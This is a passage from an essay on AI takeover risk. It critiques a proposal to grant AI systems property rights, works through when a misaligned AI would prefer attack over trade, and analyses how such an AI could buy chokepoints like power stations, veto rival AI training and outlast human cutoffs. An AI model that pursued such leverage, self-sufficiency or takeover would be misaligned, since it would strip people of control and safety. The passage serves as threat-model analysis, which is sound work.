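In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and a misaligned AI would begin in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A legal right not to be harmed would change little, because neither side would gain much by respecting it. They propose instead letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. Both sides could then profit from many small exchanges, and would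 lose those profits by going to war.

Suppose an AI gains g from trade each year, and there is a 90% chance that trade continues from one year to the next. Then

value of peace to the AI = g / (1 − 0.9) = 10g.

If the AI could gain 40 by attacking, it prefers peace as long as g, its yearly gain from peace, is above 4. When g is 10, peace is worth 100 and the AI has a strong reason to keep it. If robots then take over most human work and g falls to 3, peace is worth only 30, and the AI does better by attacking.

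That is the main weakness of the proposal, because trade protects people least when they most need protection. An AI gains from employing people only if their work is worth more than the land and energy it could take from them. This limits the reply economists would make, that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Most owners stopped keeping horses after lorries arrived, even though horses could still pull carts.

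Property rights might also help an AI acquire chokepoints, because it could buy power stations instead of seizing them. Courts can enforce contracts only against a party weaker than the state, so Fearon's commitment problem returns once the AI is stronger than the state. Trade could still be valuable while people and the AI need each other, particularly if people use the time to build workarounds. Trade might also give an AI that doubts it would win a fight a reason to reveal itself.

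### Veto, command and stalemate

A chokepoint gives an AI a veto over an activity when the AI can detect the activity, can sustain the effort of stopping it indefinitely, and demands only that people refrain from it. The most plausible example is a ban on training rival AIs. Denying people access to what it controls may be enough to enforce the veto, but the AI must also be able to outlast any attempt to cut off its labour, power and hardware. To hold the veto permanently, it must therefore be self-sufficient or keep the loyalty of everyone it depends on.

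Commanding people requires much more, because the AI would have to keep control of the system, check people's work and convince them that obeying would actually spare them. Command is most useful to an AI while it still depends on human labour, but that is also when people can hurt it most by refusing. By the time it could give orders safely, it might need people to do very little.

If neither side can outlast the other, or neither is willing to bear the first month of a cutoff, they are in a stalemate. People in a stalemate are under threat but not disempowered, because they still have a realistic way to recover control. The stalemate is unlikely to last. The AI may gain a lasting veto if it becomes self-sufficient before people finish their workarounds. If people finish first, they no longer need what it controls.
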